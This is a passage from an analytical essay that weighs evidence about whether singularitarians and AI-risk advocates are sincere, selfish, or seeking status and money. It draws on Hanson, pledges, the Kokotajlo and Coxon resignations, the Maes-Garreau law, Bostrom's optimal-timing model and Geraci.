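Speakers are self-serving if they lie or deceive themselves, but not if they are sincere and happen to profit. Selection is harder to classify. Everyone in a field may be honest and have formed their opinions without thinking of money, yet the public may hear mostly from the worried ones because they have the salaries and platforms. Accusing any of them of bad faith would then be unfair, but treating their agreement as an independent poll of informed people would also be a mistake.

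Sacrifice is good evidence against lying, because a liar has little reason to give things up for a belief he doesn't hold. It is much weaker evidence against self-deception, because people who have talked themselves into a belief will often sacrifice a great deal for it. It is no evidence against selection, because the people in a field could all be willing to give up everything they own and still have got in because they held the same opinion.

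### Hanson's challenge

In his blog post *Further Than Africa*, Robin Hanson argued that most people who say they care about the distant future don't. He asked readers to imagine people who claim to care about poor Africans but send them nothing. One says Africa is far away and thieves would probably take the money. Another says that working an ordinary job helps the world economy, which eventually helps Africans. A third gives to a neighbour and trusts each neighbour to pass help along until it reaches Africa. Hanson asked whether anyone would believe these people, especially if they still sent nothing after somebody offered to multiply their gifts by a million.

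The multiplication is compound interest. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia on the condition that part of the money stay invested for two hundred years, and by 1990 the two funds held several million dollars. Hanson pointed out that nobody now tries this on a large scale, although a small gift could become enormous. In a talk at Oxford, he said this suggested that few people care much about the distant future. His listeners gave the same excuses as the imaginary people. They said that they already gave to charity, that their jobs built the economy, that thieves might take the money, that people in the future would be rich, and that it was better to give to their children and trust them to do the same.

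Some of those excuses are better than Hanson allows. At 5% a year after inflation, money grows a millionfold in about 283 years. But suppose that people meanwhile get 2% richer each year, and that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. Then the gift's value to its recipients grows by only about 3% a year. That would still be a huge gain over three centuries, but a 3% chance each year that a government seizes the money, trustees waste it or a war destroys it would cancel the expected gain. Reasonable people could estimate that risk at above or below 3%, so their refusal to set up such a fund is weak evidence of how much they care.

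Singularitarians can also reply that someone who expects a singularity within fifty years cannot count on three centuries of interest. Fifty years at 5% multiplies a gift only about elevenfold, and after the singularity there may be nobody to receive the money, or people may be too rich to need it. Such a person would do better to spend the money now on making the singularity go well than to leave it in a trust fund, so Hanson's test cannot tell a sincere singularitarian from an indifferent one. The test works better on people who expect ordinary history to continue for centuries.

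Two surviving comments on the post make other objections. One reader asked how somebody who could have done a lot of good in this way "was supposed to know". This is a fair point about the past, since few people in Franklin's time could have foreseen two centuries of growth, but it is weaker when applied to people who have heard Hanson's talk. Another reader had never thought much of the "insincerity hypothesis" and found Hanson's statements unreasonable, but joked that Hanson could hardly be expected to stop calling his audience hypocrites.

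Hanson's claim that no one tries is also slightly out of date. In 2021 the charity Founders Pledge opened a Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations for use decades or centuries later. The fund is tiny compared with what effective altruists spend each year, so his broader observation still holds.

Hanson's argument is strongest against the listeners who said that their jobs or their local charities help the future. These may help, but people who care nothing for the future also have jobs and give to the local hospital, so these things cannot be evidence of concern. An act is evidence of concern only if people who care about the future do it more often than people who don't.

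### How much a sacrifice proves

An example with invented numbers shows how to reason from a costly signal, though nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose 5% of people who sincerely fear AI would give up a large sum of money because of that fear, and 0.5% of everyone else would give it up for some other reason. A sincere person is then ten times as likely to make the sacrifice, so seeing someone make it multiplies the odds that they are sincere by ten.

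The final odds depend on the starting odds. If 1,000 of a company's 5,000 employees are sincere, the odds that a randomly chosen employee is sincere are one to four, or 20%. If 50 of the sincere employees and 20 of the other 4,000 would make the sacrifice, then 50 of the 70 people who make it are sincere, or about 71%. An observer who started at even odds would end at ten to one, or about 91%.

A hidden reward can make a sacrifice much weaker evidence of sincerity. If people who give up the money can expect fame, a book contract or a good job with an organisation that admires them, more of the insincere employees will find it worthwhile. If 2.5% of them do it instead of 0.5%, that makes 100 insincere people, and the 50 sincere ones are only a third of the total. The sacrifice looks the same from outside, but it now only doubles the odds that the person is sincere. The reward can have this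 effect even if the person isn't thinking about it.

A single case is also easy to misread. About 25 people in the company would make the sacrifice if nobody were sincere, and about 250 would if everybody were. A journalist who profiles one of them learns something about that person but almost nothing about the company, because there would be someone to profile either way. Learning about the company would require counting how many people made the sacrifice. Searching for sacrifices can also weaken the evidence about the individual, because anyone who looks through a researcher's salary, donations, diet and housing will find something that looks like a sacrifice for almost anybody.

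Not making the sacrifice is only weak evidence of insincerity. In this example, 95% of the sincere employees and 99.5% of the others keep the money, so learning that someone kept it lowers the chance that they are sincere from 20% to about 19%. Most people with strong convictions never quit their jobs or give everything away, though critics sometimes say that people who really feared AI would do so.

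### Pledges, donations and careers

The largest body of evidence on giving comes from effective altruists, many of whom are not singularitarians. More than 10,000 people have signed the 10% Pledge run by Giving What We Can, a group founded in Oxford in 2009. They promise to give a tenth of their income, usually until they retire, to the charities they think do the most good. Someone who earns $80,000 a year would give $8,000 a year, or $320,000 over forty years.

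Signing the Giving What We Can pledge costs nothing on the day, so the evidence of concern is in the donations that follow. Giving What We Can cannot enforce the pledge and relies on members to report their own donations. Its evaluation of 2020 to 2022 found that members become less likely to record a donation over time, but those who keep recording tend to give more, so the average per member did not fall. Some of the members who stopped recording have surely stopped giving, and others have only stopped reporting, so the true rate of keeping the pledge is uncertain. Fewer than 1% of donors gave about half of the total that members recorded.

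The pledge is fairly good evidence that thousands of people will pay to help strangers. It is weaker evidence of concern for the future, because many members give mainly to fight disease and poverty among people alive today. It also doesn't rule out group loyalty as a motive. Mormons give a tenth of their income too, in far greater numbers, and their church requires tithing for entry to its temples. Effective altruists face no such rule, but a person whose friends have all signed may find it awkward not to.

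Very rich donors are harder to judge. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that all its co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they do, the sums will far exceed everything ordinary members give. But someone with a billion dollars who gives away 80% still has $200 million and will live much as before. Sacrifice depends on what a person has to do without, so a nurse who gives 10% may provide stronger evidence of concern than a billionaire who gives 80%, even though the billionaire's money does far more.

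Changing careers can cost more than a pledge to donate, but a survey of donations won't count the lost income. An engineer who could earn $400,000 at a technology company but accepts $150,000 at a safety nonprofit (again, invented figures) gives up $250,000 a year before tax, which is more than most people who sign the pledge earn.

Many career changes in this field involve no sacrifice, however. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group in effective altruism, has long told people worried about AI that they might do the most good inside the leading companies, where safety researchers earn far more than academics. A philosophy graduate who follows that advice may be sincere and still become much richer by doing so. Even low-paid jobs can have less visible benefits, such as friends, housing and the respect of people one admires. To judge whether someone gave anything up, an observer would need to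 know what that person would otherwise have done, and few outsiders do.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's equity

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to handle advanced AI responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although by his own account the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

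He didn't lose his equity in the end. After Kelsey Piper reported on the agreements in Vox that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's equity. This does little to weaken the signal, because the signal depends on what he thought he would lose when he refused to sign, and he had no good reason then to expect OpenAI to let him keep the equity.

Kokotajlo later became well known as the founder of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* was very widely read. His case is strong evidence against the charge of lying, because a person who thought the danger was imaginary could have signed and kept the money. A cynic could say that he gave up the money because he planned to make a career of speaking, but in April 2024 that would have been a very risky bet with his family's savings. His case is weaker evidence of concern for distant generations, because he also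 expected very powerful AI within a few years, when he and his family would be alive.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a post on X and said he was leaving the industry altogether. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to *They're 'playing with our lives'* (The Brussels Times, 2026), he had left OpenAI for Anthropic in search of a more cautious company. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Coxon did not dismiss the companies' safety work as fake but thought it inadequate given the competitive pressure on them. He said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped.

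Coxon left Anthropic before he owned any of his equity, according to *Scoop*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026). He said he had been there for four months, and employees have to stay for six before any equity vests. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. Other researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety, but Mills noted that they did so after years of work and presumably kept their stock. Coxon's loss was probably large, since Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market, which would have made employees' equity easier to sell.

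The timing is odd if he wanted only to do good with the money. He could have waited two months, collected the equity and given it all to a safety charity. Perhaps he thought it wrong to stay another day, or thought the matter too urgent to wait. He may also have seen that people would take a warning more seriously from someone with nothing to gain. Even if he calculated that, he could still have believed the warning, and he gave up the equity either way.

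Several facts make the sacrifice smaller or harder to interpret. He still owns valuable equity in OpenAI, so he could more easily afford to walk away. He criticised both companies, so he wasn't obviously trying to raise the value of those remaining shares. His resignation post also had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Mills. He could not have counted on that, though he must have hoped that many people would read it. Both people who want fame and people who want to warn the world would give up something for such an audience.

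Ben Goertzel makes the most detailed case against the popular version of the story. He is an AI developer who was once the Singularity Institute's director of research, and he has long argued against slowing AI down. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". But he argues that Coxon was a committed effective altruist before he worked on a leading model, joined the companies to change them from inside, and, with the movement's help, timed his exit for the greatest effect.

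Goertzel's first piece of evidence is that Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college of "political technology", in 2021. Newspeak House's *Fellowship* page does list him in that year's cohort, but it gives his subject as "applying mathematics and data science to inefficient markets" and doesn't mention AI safety or effective altruism. The other 2021 fellows included an economist who studied discrimination in the rental market and a researcher who worked on refugee settlements. One member of the following year's cohort lists effective altruism as an interest, but a place at the college is poor evidence that any particular fellow was drawn to the movement.

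Goertzel also says that Newspeak House has reportedly received money from two effective altruist grant-making funds, the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. He sees Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, behind both funds. The foundation's tax return, *Form 990-PF*, confirms that it supported them. This connects the foundation to the funds but not to Coxon. Students do not usually share the opinions of everyone who has given their college a grant.

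The claim about a scholarship would matter more if it were true. Goertzel reports that Good Ventures awarded Coxon $20,159 in 2022 under a "long-term future scholarship" programme. His source is a reading of the foundation's filings by the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities, and he calls the exact figure "online gossip". The foundation's return for the year from July 2022 lists grantees alphabetically, and Coxon does not appear where his name would fall. That doesn't refute the claim, because an award from the first half of 2022 would belong in the previous return, and a scholarship might have reached him through another organisation. Open Philanthropy, which advised Good Ventures, recommended about $2.2 million in scholarships in June 2022, but those were for undergraduates. Coxon was by then about 23 and had already been a fellow at Newspeak House,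 so Goertzel may have a different programme in mind.

Even if Goertzel is right about all of it, a $20,000 grant four years earlier is small beside the equity Coxon gave up, and could hardly have been payment for resigning. Earlier ties would count slightly in favour of his sincerity, since they would mean that he feared AI before he had a large audience for saying so. But they would weaken the idea that he was an ordinary engineer frightened by the work itself. Someone who entered the industry already expecting disaster is a less independent witness than someone who changed their mind there. Goertzel's evidence would also make loyalty to a group a more plausible motive.

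Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) later cited unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety figures, had booked his interviews. Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation. If the sources are right, his statement was misleading, and people would have reason to treat his other statements about himself with more caution. But accepting help with publicity doesn't show indifference to the cause, and the firm's help could not have restored the equity he lost.

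Even a fully convincing sacrifice would not show whom Coxon made it for. In his resignation post he wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and that AI could kill "us all" by the end of the decade. A selfish person might share that fear but would probably not have acted as he did, because one resignation could reduce his own risk of death only very slightly, and the equity was worth a lot to him if he survived. Concern for other people, or a wish for their admiration, therefore explains his resignation better than fear for himself does. Neither his post nor his resignation can show whether those other people include anyone not yet born.

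Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, shares much of Coxon's fear and has kept his job. In a reply to the resignation, quoted by Stanciuc, he wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe. He could mean all this and still stay, because he may think a worried person does more good in that job than whoever would replace him, and most sincere employees stay anyway. His admission that his employer has no plan is better evidence about his sincerity than his decision to stay, since few people would expect to be rewarded for saying so in public.

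## The argument that singularitarians mainly want to escape death

Many critics suspect that singularitarians simply don't want to die. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

- Many singularitarians hope to live until technology cures ageing.
- People tend to believe what they hope.
- So singularitarians expect a singularity because they want one to save them, and their concern for humanity is really concern for themselves.

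The conclusion goes further than the premises allow. Someone who wants to live can also want other people to live, as a cancer patient who raises money for research usually does. The argument also explains hope about AI much better than fear of it. MIRI expects superhuman AI to kill everyone by default, and people don't adopt that belief for comfort. A critic could reply that people who dread death see threats everywhere, but fear of death would then explain optimism and pessimism about AI equally well, so neither would be evidence of that fear.

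### Who hopes to live for ever

The obvious example is Ray Kurzweil, who said in his 2005 book that he took about 250 supplements a day. According to a newspaper profile quoted by John Horgan in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, Kurzweil "intends to live for hundreds of years" and to bring back the dead, including his father. Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman also wrote a book subtitled *Nine Steps to Living Well Forever* and started a company that sells health supplements.

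Horgan debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit and found him "all too sincere", but also wondered whether he now said these things only to sell books, lectures and pills. These two views are hard to reconcile, and Kurzweil's habit of taking 250 pills a day supports the first, since he could sell pills without taking that many himself. His regimen is good evidence that he hopes to live until the singularity, but it doesn't show how much or how little he cares about other people.

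Few singularitarians go that far. Signing up for cryonics is a broader measure of the wish to escape death, since it costs money and offers little to people who don't want a longer life. In LessWrong's surveys of the early 2010s, roughly one respondent in twenty had signed up. The main American providers have a few thousand members, or about one for every 100,000 Americans, so the rate among LessWrong readers was thousands of times higher than among the public. Still, most respondents had not signed up, although many could have paid through a life insurance policy for a few hundred dollars a year. Some of them surely wanted to live longer but thought cryonics wouldn't work, or never got round to the paperwork.

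The whole purpose of some neighbouring groups is to live for ever. *There is Mind All Over the Body* (Cohen, 2021), a doctoral thesis in religious studies, reports fieldwork at three places: the cryonics organisation Alcor in Scottsdale, Arizona; People Unlimited, an "immortalist" group in the same city; and RAADfest, a yearly festival in Las Vegas against ageing and death. Members of People Unlimited say they are proof that physical immortality is possible, even though their founder has died. Two sayings among these activists are that "every death is a suicide" and that people should "live long enough to live forever", which means looking after themselves until the technology arrives. Cohen argues that these healthy people treat mortality as an illness that everybody has.

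The cryonicists were less defiant, accepting that they would die and trying to improve their odds of being revived. Cohen examines the cases of Alcor patients including Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician with a brain tumour who had gone to court for the right to be frozen before it killed him.

Cohen sought out people who campaign for longer life, so the thesis cannot be used to estimate how many singularitarians share their wish. It does describe people who say openly that they want to live for ever, without presenting this as concern for humanity.

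Cryonics also makes it harder to separate selfish from unselfish concern for the future. Someone Alcor freezes in 2035 may have to wait two centuries for revival, and will need civilisation to survive and people to still be willing to revive them. A cryonicist could therefore work to prevent dangers far beyond an ordinary lifetime for entirely selfish reasons.

### What the founding definition says about motive

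Yudkowsky's *Principles* did not require members to be unselfish, even under Globalism, the rule that they must share most people's fate. "It's not that we demand altruism," Yudkowsky wrote. People could be "in it for the godhood", as long as they believed that godhood was available to everyone else too.

He applied the rule to bleaker expectations too. Someone who believed the singularity would exterminate humanity and go on to better things had to believe it would exterminate them as well. Someone who thought the first group to develop AI would control the universe had to be willing to let a fellow singularitarian develop it first.

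Yudkowsky said he was avoiding criticism of selfishness because several transhumanist philosophies were based on it. But he thought that if people who wanted a singularity only for themselves took over the word "singularitarian", others would be right to call singularitarians Nazis. The definition therefore does not exclude people who join in order to live for ever, and it is not evidence that members are altruistic.

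Yudkowsky's own reasons were mixed. He wrote that 150,000 people died every day and that he was working to stop it. His worry that people would die of old age during a delay was partly personal, since all four of his grandparents were alive and he wanted them to stay that way. He was about twenty, so a ten-year delay would have endangered them far more than him. He also described a reward that was selfish but unrelated to escaping death. He said that trying to save the world freed him from guilt about other people's suffering, and called this "a nice feeling".

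In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky wrote that even if everyone knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, himself included, creating one might still be a goal all of humanity could share. Dying to create something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age. He was twenty and didn't expect to die this way, which made the view easier to express, and he now campaigns to prevent such an extinction. But someone who mainly wanted to stay alive would have had little reason to write the passage.

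### Whether hope sets the date

If people's hopes shape their predictions, those who want the singularity to save them from death should expect it to come just before they would die. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, thought she saw this pattern among her colleagues. For a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she gathered as many people as she could find who had publicly predicted that humans would upload their minds into computers. She compared each predicted date with the year the person would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched for everyone.

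Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, retold the story in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog The Technium, and named the pattern after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed a similar hope. Kelly's "law" is that most favourable predictions about technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them. This is much weaker than what Maes reportedly found, since a thirty-year-old who expects a singularity within ten years also fits it. Kelly also collected predictions of the singularity. About half fell within the predictor's lifetime, and to get that figure he had to assume that everyone would live to 100.

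Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the law systematically. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had compiled 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 included a timeline. Stuart Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year for human-level AI. For 55 of them, he and Kaj Sotala could estimate when the predictor was likely to die. Only 12 of the 55 dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's estimated death, and they concluded that the law was false in these data. The institute had an interest in the answer, but Armstrong and Sotala published the data and invited readers to make their own estimates.

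The count is strong evidence against a pattern that supposedly held for everyone, but weaker evidence against a mild tendency, because Armstrong and Sotala did not work out how many dates would fall near the predictor's death by chance. If the dates were spread evenly over ninety years, for example, about 11% would fall in any ten-year window, and 22% would be double that. Some of the matches could also come from a habit of predicting AI about twenty years away. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, which for an expert of about sixty is also close to the end of an ordinary life.

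Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported a spreadsheet error in the 2012 paper, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The error undermined their finding that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. That finding is separate from their count of predicted dates near the predictor's death.

Comparing forecasters of different ages is a better test. If they place AI at the end of their own lives, a 70-year-old should expect a much shorter wait than a 30-year-old. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that in a later version of the same database, the correlation between age and expected wait was −0.017, so age explained only about 0.03% of the variation.

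Surveys of AI researchers point the same way, though few of those researchers would call themselves singularitarians. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) analysed answers from 352 machine-learning researchers, 21% of those they had contacted. Years since starting a PhD did not predict when researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task (p = 0.47). If anything, senior researchers expected a slightly longer wait. Region mattered far more. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected to wait 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected to wait 74, a gap too large to be explained by differences in remaining lifespan. However, the typical respondent had worked in the field for only six years, so the survey included too few old researchers to be a very sensitive test.

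AI Impacts proposed a more direct test of wishful thinking, which is whether people who expect AI to be good also expect it sooner. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) provides such a test, using a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers. It relates each researcher's forecast to how good or bad they thought the long-run effects would be, their familiarity with AI safety, and the wording of the question. Only the wording made a statistically significant difference.

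These tests all concern human-level AI, which by itself would not save anyone from death. AI Impacts thinks the law might still hold for mind uploading, which Maes had asked about. Kurzweil's dates fit it loosely, since he turns 81 in 2029 and would be 97 in 2045. But even if every singularitarian expected a singularity within their own lifetime, hope might not be the cause, because people who expect one in 2300 have much less reason to join a movement about it.

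### Selfish people and mind uploading

Psychologists have looked for a link between selfish personalities and support for mind uploading, a transhumanist hope. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, found that Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate other people for one's own ends, predicted moral approval of the technology. They had expected psychopathy to be the predictor. According to Neuroscience News' *Machiavellianism Predicts Approval of Mind Upload Technology*, psychopathy was connected with approval only through Machiavellianism. Laakasuo and colleagues concluded that people with antisocial personalities might adopt mind uploading in disproportionate numbers. They noted that AI safety researchers, some of whom critics suspect of selfishness, had already raised this concern.

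People can approve of a technology without belonging to a movement that promotes it. Suppose one person in ten is highly Machiavellian, and 40% of them approve of uploading, compared with 20% of everyone else (all invented figures). Out of 1,000 people, 40 Machiavellians and 180 others would approve, so more than four in five of those who approved would not be highly Machiavellian. Joining a group and working for it for years would then select for quite different traits, such as patience and enjoyment of long arguments.

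Other dark traits don't follow the same pattern. *Human enhancement and personality* (Grinschgl, Tawakol and Neubauer, 2022) found that people high in grandiose narcissism made more negative assumptions about enhancement. Fear of death may be a better guide to who likes uploading. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), a survey of 1,007 people, cites earlier research in which people who feared death more were more likely to approve of uploading. In the survey, approval was lowest among people who believed in a soul or an afterlife and felt strongly that their existence mattered. Most transhumanists and rationalists who answer surveys have no religion, so uploading quite plausibly attracts some of them because it is the only afterlife they can believe in.

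### When self-interest favours waiting

A person who wants to live could have reason either to hurry AI or to delay it. The choice depends on the risk *p* that launching a superintelligence now kills everyone, the amount *d* by which another year of safety work would cut that risk, and the person's chance *m* of dying of something else during that year.

If the launch happens now, the person survives with probability 1 − *p*. If it happens next year, they must first live through the year and then survive a launch whose risk has fallen to *p* − *d*. A selfish person who expects superintelligence to cure ageing therefore gains from the delay only if

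(1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *d*) > 1 − *p*,

which is the same as *d* > *m*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*). The table gives the smallest cut in risk, in percentage points, that would make a year's delay worthwhile for people of different ages.

| Person | Chance of dying this year | Cut needed if the risk is 20% | Cut needed if the risk is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult of about 30 | 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Adult in their early sixties | 1% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
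| Adult in their late seventies | 4% | 3.3 | 0.4 |

The same formula works for someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival, with *m* as the yearly chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, ends humanity before a superintelligence can prevent it. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) similarly concludes, in general terms, that delay tends to reduce total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with all other existential dangers combined. If those other dangers come to 0.1% a year, a longtermist, like a selfish thirty-year-old, should want any one-year delay that cuts a 20% AI risk by more than 0.08 points.

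A call for delay is therefore very weak evidence of motive when it comes from a young person, but stronger evidence when it comes from an old one. If a year of safety work would cut the risk from 20% to 19%, waiting would be good for humanity but bad for a selfish person of 78.

This inference is weaker in two cases. An old person who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone may want delay for selfish reasons, because a launch offers them so little hope. And an old person who doesn't expect superintelligence to extend their life loses nothing by waiting. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, is 78 and has put the risk that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. In 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe. Signing looks like concern for others if he expects superintelligence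 to extend his life, but is much less informative if he doesn't.

### Bostrom's case for speed

Nick Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people that future generations matter enormously, but his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people already alive. He compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

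In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everybody immediately, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40. Any risk below about 97% is then worth taking. This result depends heavily on curing ageing. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%.

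Bostrom then considers what happens if people can wait while safety improves. In most of his cases, the best delay is a few years at most. It is longer if people care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives, and he notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. It is shorter if life after the launch would be much better than life now. His practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to develop the capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. During the pause, researchers can study the real system.

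Bostrom's model overstates the harm of waiting because it gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, or one in forty. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. This lower rate is compatible with an average of 40 years left because most people die late in life. Suppose the AI risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With a 2.5% death rate, the best wait under his basic formula is about eight months. With a 0.75% rate, it is about eleven years, or somewhat less after allowing for the ageing of people now alive.

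Whichever figure is right, wanting superintelligence soon for the sake of those 170,000 people a day isn't selfish, even if it leaves out future generations. But the survival argument treats anyone who hopes for a cure for ageing as wanting it only for themselves.

Bostrom accepts that, from narrow self-interest, the old, sick and poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. But he warns that what people say they want may not match their interests. An old woman may prefer caution because she loves her grandchild. Others may care about future generations, want glory or profit, or misjudge what is good for them. These are reasons to be careful about inferring a person's motive from the launch date they prefer.

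Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, found the paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that many people now alive, himself included, care about future generations, so a calculation that leaves this out does not serve even existing people. Bostrom does count existing people's love for one another, but thinks that concern for grandchildren and concern for grandparents roughly cancel out. Häggström also suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

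Bostrom notes in his paper that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of people killed. By the same arithmetic, it would be worth launching a superintelligence that was certain to kill 96% of humanity and gave the rest 1,400 years each. Hardly anyone would agree to that, which supports the complaint about preferences, since people evidently care about more than average life expectancy.

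Häggström also complains that Bostrom can disown any reckless conclusion by saying that he only explored one point of view. Bostrom did open the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with a warning that other important factors would affect which timing was best overall, and that he might never write the planned analysis of existential risk. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, nevertheless covered the paper under a heading that omits the warning, "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

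Bostrom is 53 and Häggström is 58. Each has roughly a one in 200 chance of dying in the next year, so fear of death cannot easily explain why Bostrom argues for speed and Häggström calls it abhorrent.

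## The argument that warnings bring money, status and power

Singularitarians may have motives other than survival, since people who warn about the future or make promises about it can gain respect, research grants, customers and influence over the law. *Strange Stability* (2026), an essay comparing AI experts with the physicists of the nuclear age, claims that any scientific argument about AI is also "a fight over who will get money and influence". Even if that is true, it applies to experts on every side, so it can't help anyone decide whom to believe. A critic who specifies who gains, and how, makes predictions that others can check.

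### Status

Robin Hanson made the accusation about status in a blog post, *Meh Transhumanism*. He described a succession of groups that claim to speak for the future and give advice that "just happens to also raise the social status" of the people they side with. In his account, Cold War futurists promised a bright future if their side won and concluded that everyone should support its governments and big companies. Environmentalists foresaw ruin unless people followed their lead. Techno-optimists thought everything depended on brilliant engineers. Transhumanists cast themselves as defenders of an oppressed minority, the altered people of the future, and could "get tenure in the process".

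As an argument about motive, this has three steps:

- People who cared only about the future would sometimes give advice that made their own kind look unimportant.
- Groups of futurists almost never do.
- So a wish for standing shapes their advice.

The same pattern could arise without anybody wanting status. People tend to join causes they already consider important, and a group whose advice flatters nobody will struggle to recruit. Hanson describes something similar when he complains that the public ignores futurists who don't take sides in current disputes. His own post also fits the pattern, though he may still be right. In it he favours people who analyse the future without an ideology, which flatters analysts like him, and he was about to speak at a futurist conference, in a debate on futarchy, his scheme for letting betting markets guide government policy.

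Hanson also said he was "not so much against the main claims" of these groups, but their belief that they were the main people who cared about the future annoyed him.

Some singularitarian writing deserves that accusation. In *Singularity Institute and Google*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2013) quoted Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, telling readers that most people could best help save the world by donating to an organisation like his. He added that a "philanthropic banker" could do more good than a charity worker or researcher. O'Neil thought this outlook let clever men imagine themselves "joining up with gods".

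Status explains less well why singularitarians kept beliefs that brought them ridicule. In 2013, readers of O'Neil's blog were calling LessWrong a cult. A fair test of the status theory would specify in advance whose respect singularitarians wanted. Otherwise, a defender of the theory could explain any behaviour by picking a suitable audience, such as friends rather than strangers. AI researchers are a reasonable choice because the institute needed them, but telling them that their life's work may kill everyone is unlikely to win their respect.

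MIRI's reversal also counts against the theory. By asking everyone to stop building AI, it gave up the chance for its own engineers to be heroes, although warning the world can feel heroic too.

### Research money

Robert Geraci's argument is about promises more than warnings. He uses "Apocalyptic AI" to mean the hope that people will copy their minds into machines and live forever in a world of superhuman intelligence. He finds this hope mainly in popular science books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. According to the abstract of his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), listed by the Social Science Research Council, the idea matters to science because it "promotes public and private funding for robotics and AI". The publisher, Oxford University Press, says the idea also influenced the US National Science Foundation.

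The argument is that popular books make intelligent machines sound like a form of salvation. Officials, executives and donors read these books, or meet the ideas in films and magazines, and come to see robotics and AI as unusually important. They then give the field more money and prestige, and researchers benefit whether or not they believe the promises.

Geraci looked for these beliefs at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) reports that many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. Many had read Moravec's book *Mind Children*, and quite a few graduate students knew the ideas from science fiction. Geraci also surveyed robot hobbyists, partly through the website robots.net, and found that 30% had read at least one book of this kind. He concluded that most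 Western robotics research "does not and cannot depend" on such promises.

His evidence about money comes mostly from government:

- The National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored conferences at which many participants accepted the promises. William Bainbridge, who co-edited the proceedings, ran a programme at the foundation and helped to found a transhumanist group, the Order of Cosmic Engineers.
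- Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in December 2003. Geraci says that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on the field.
- A congressional committee's 2007 report on nanotechnology cited Kurzweil and discussed the singularity.
- Singularity University opened on a NASA site with money from Google and several entrepreneurs. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

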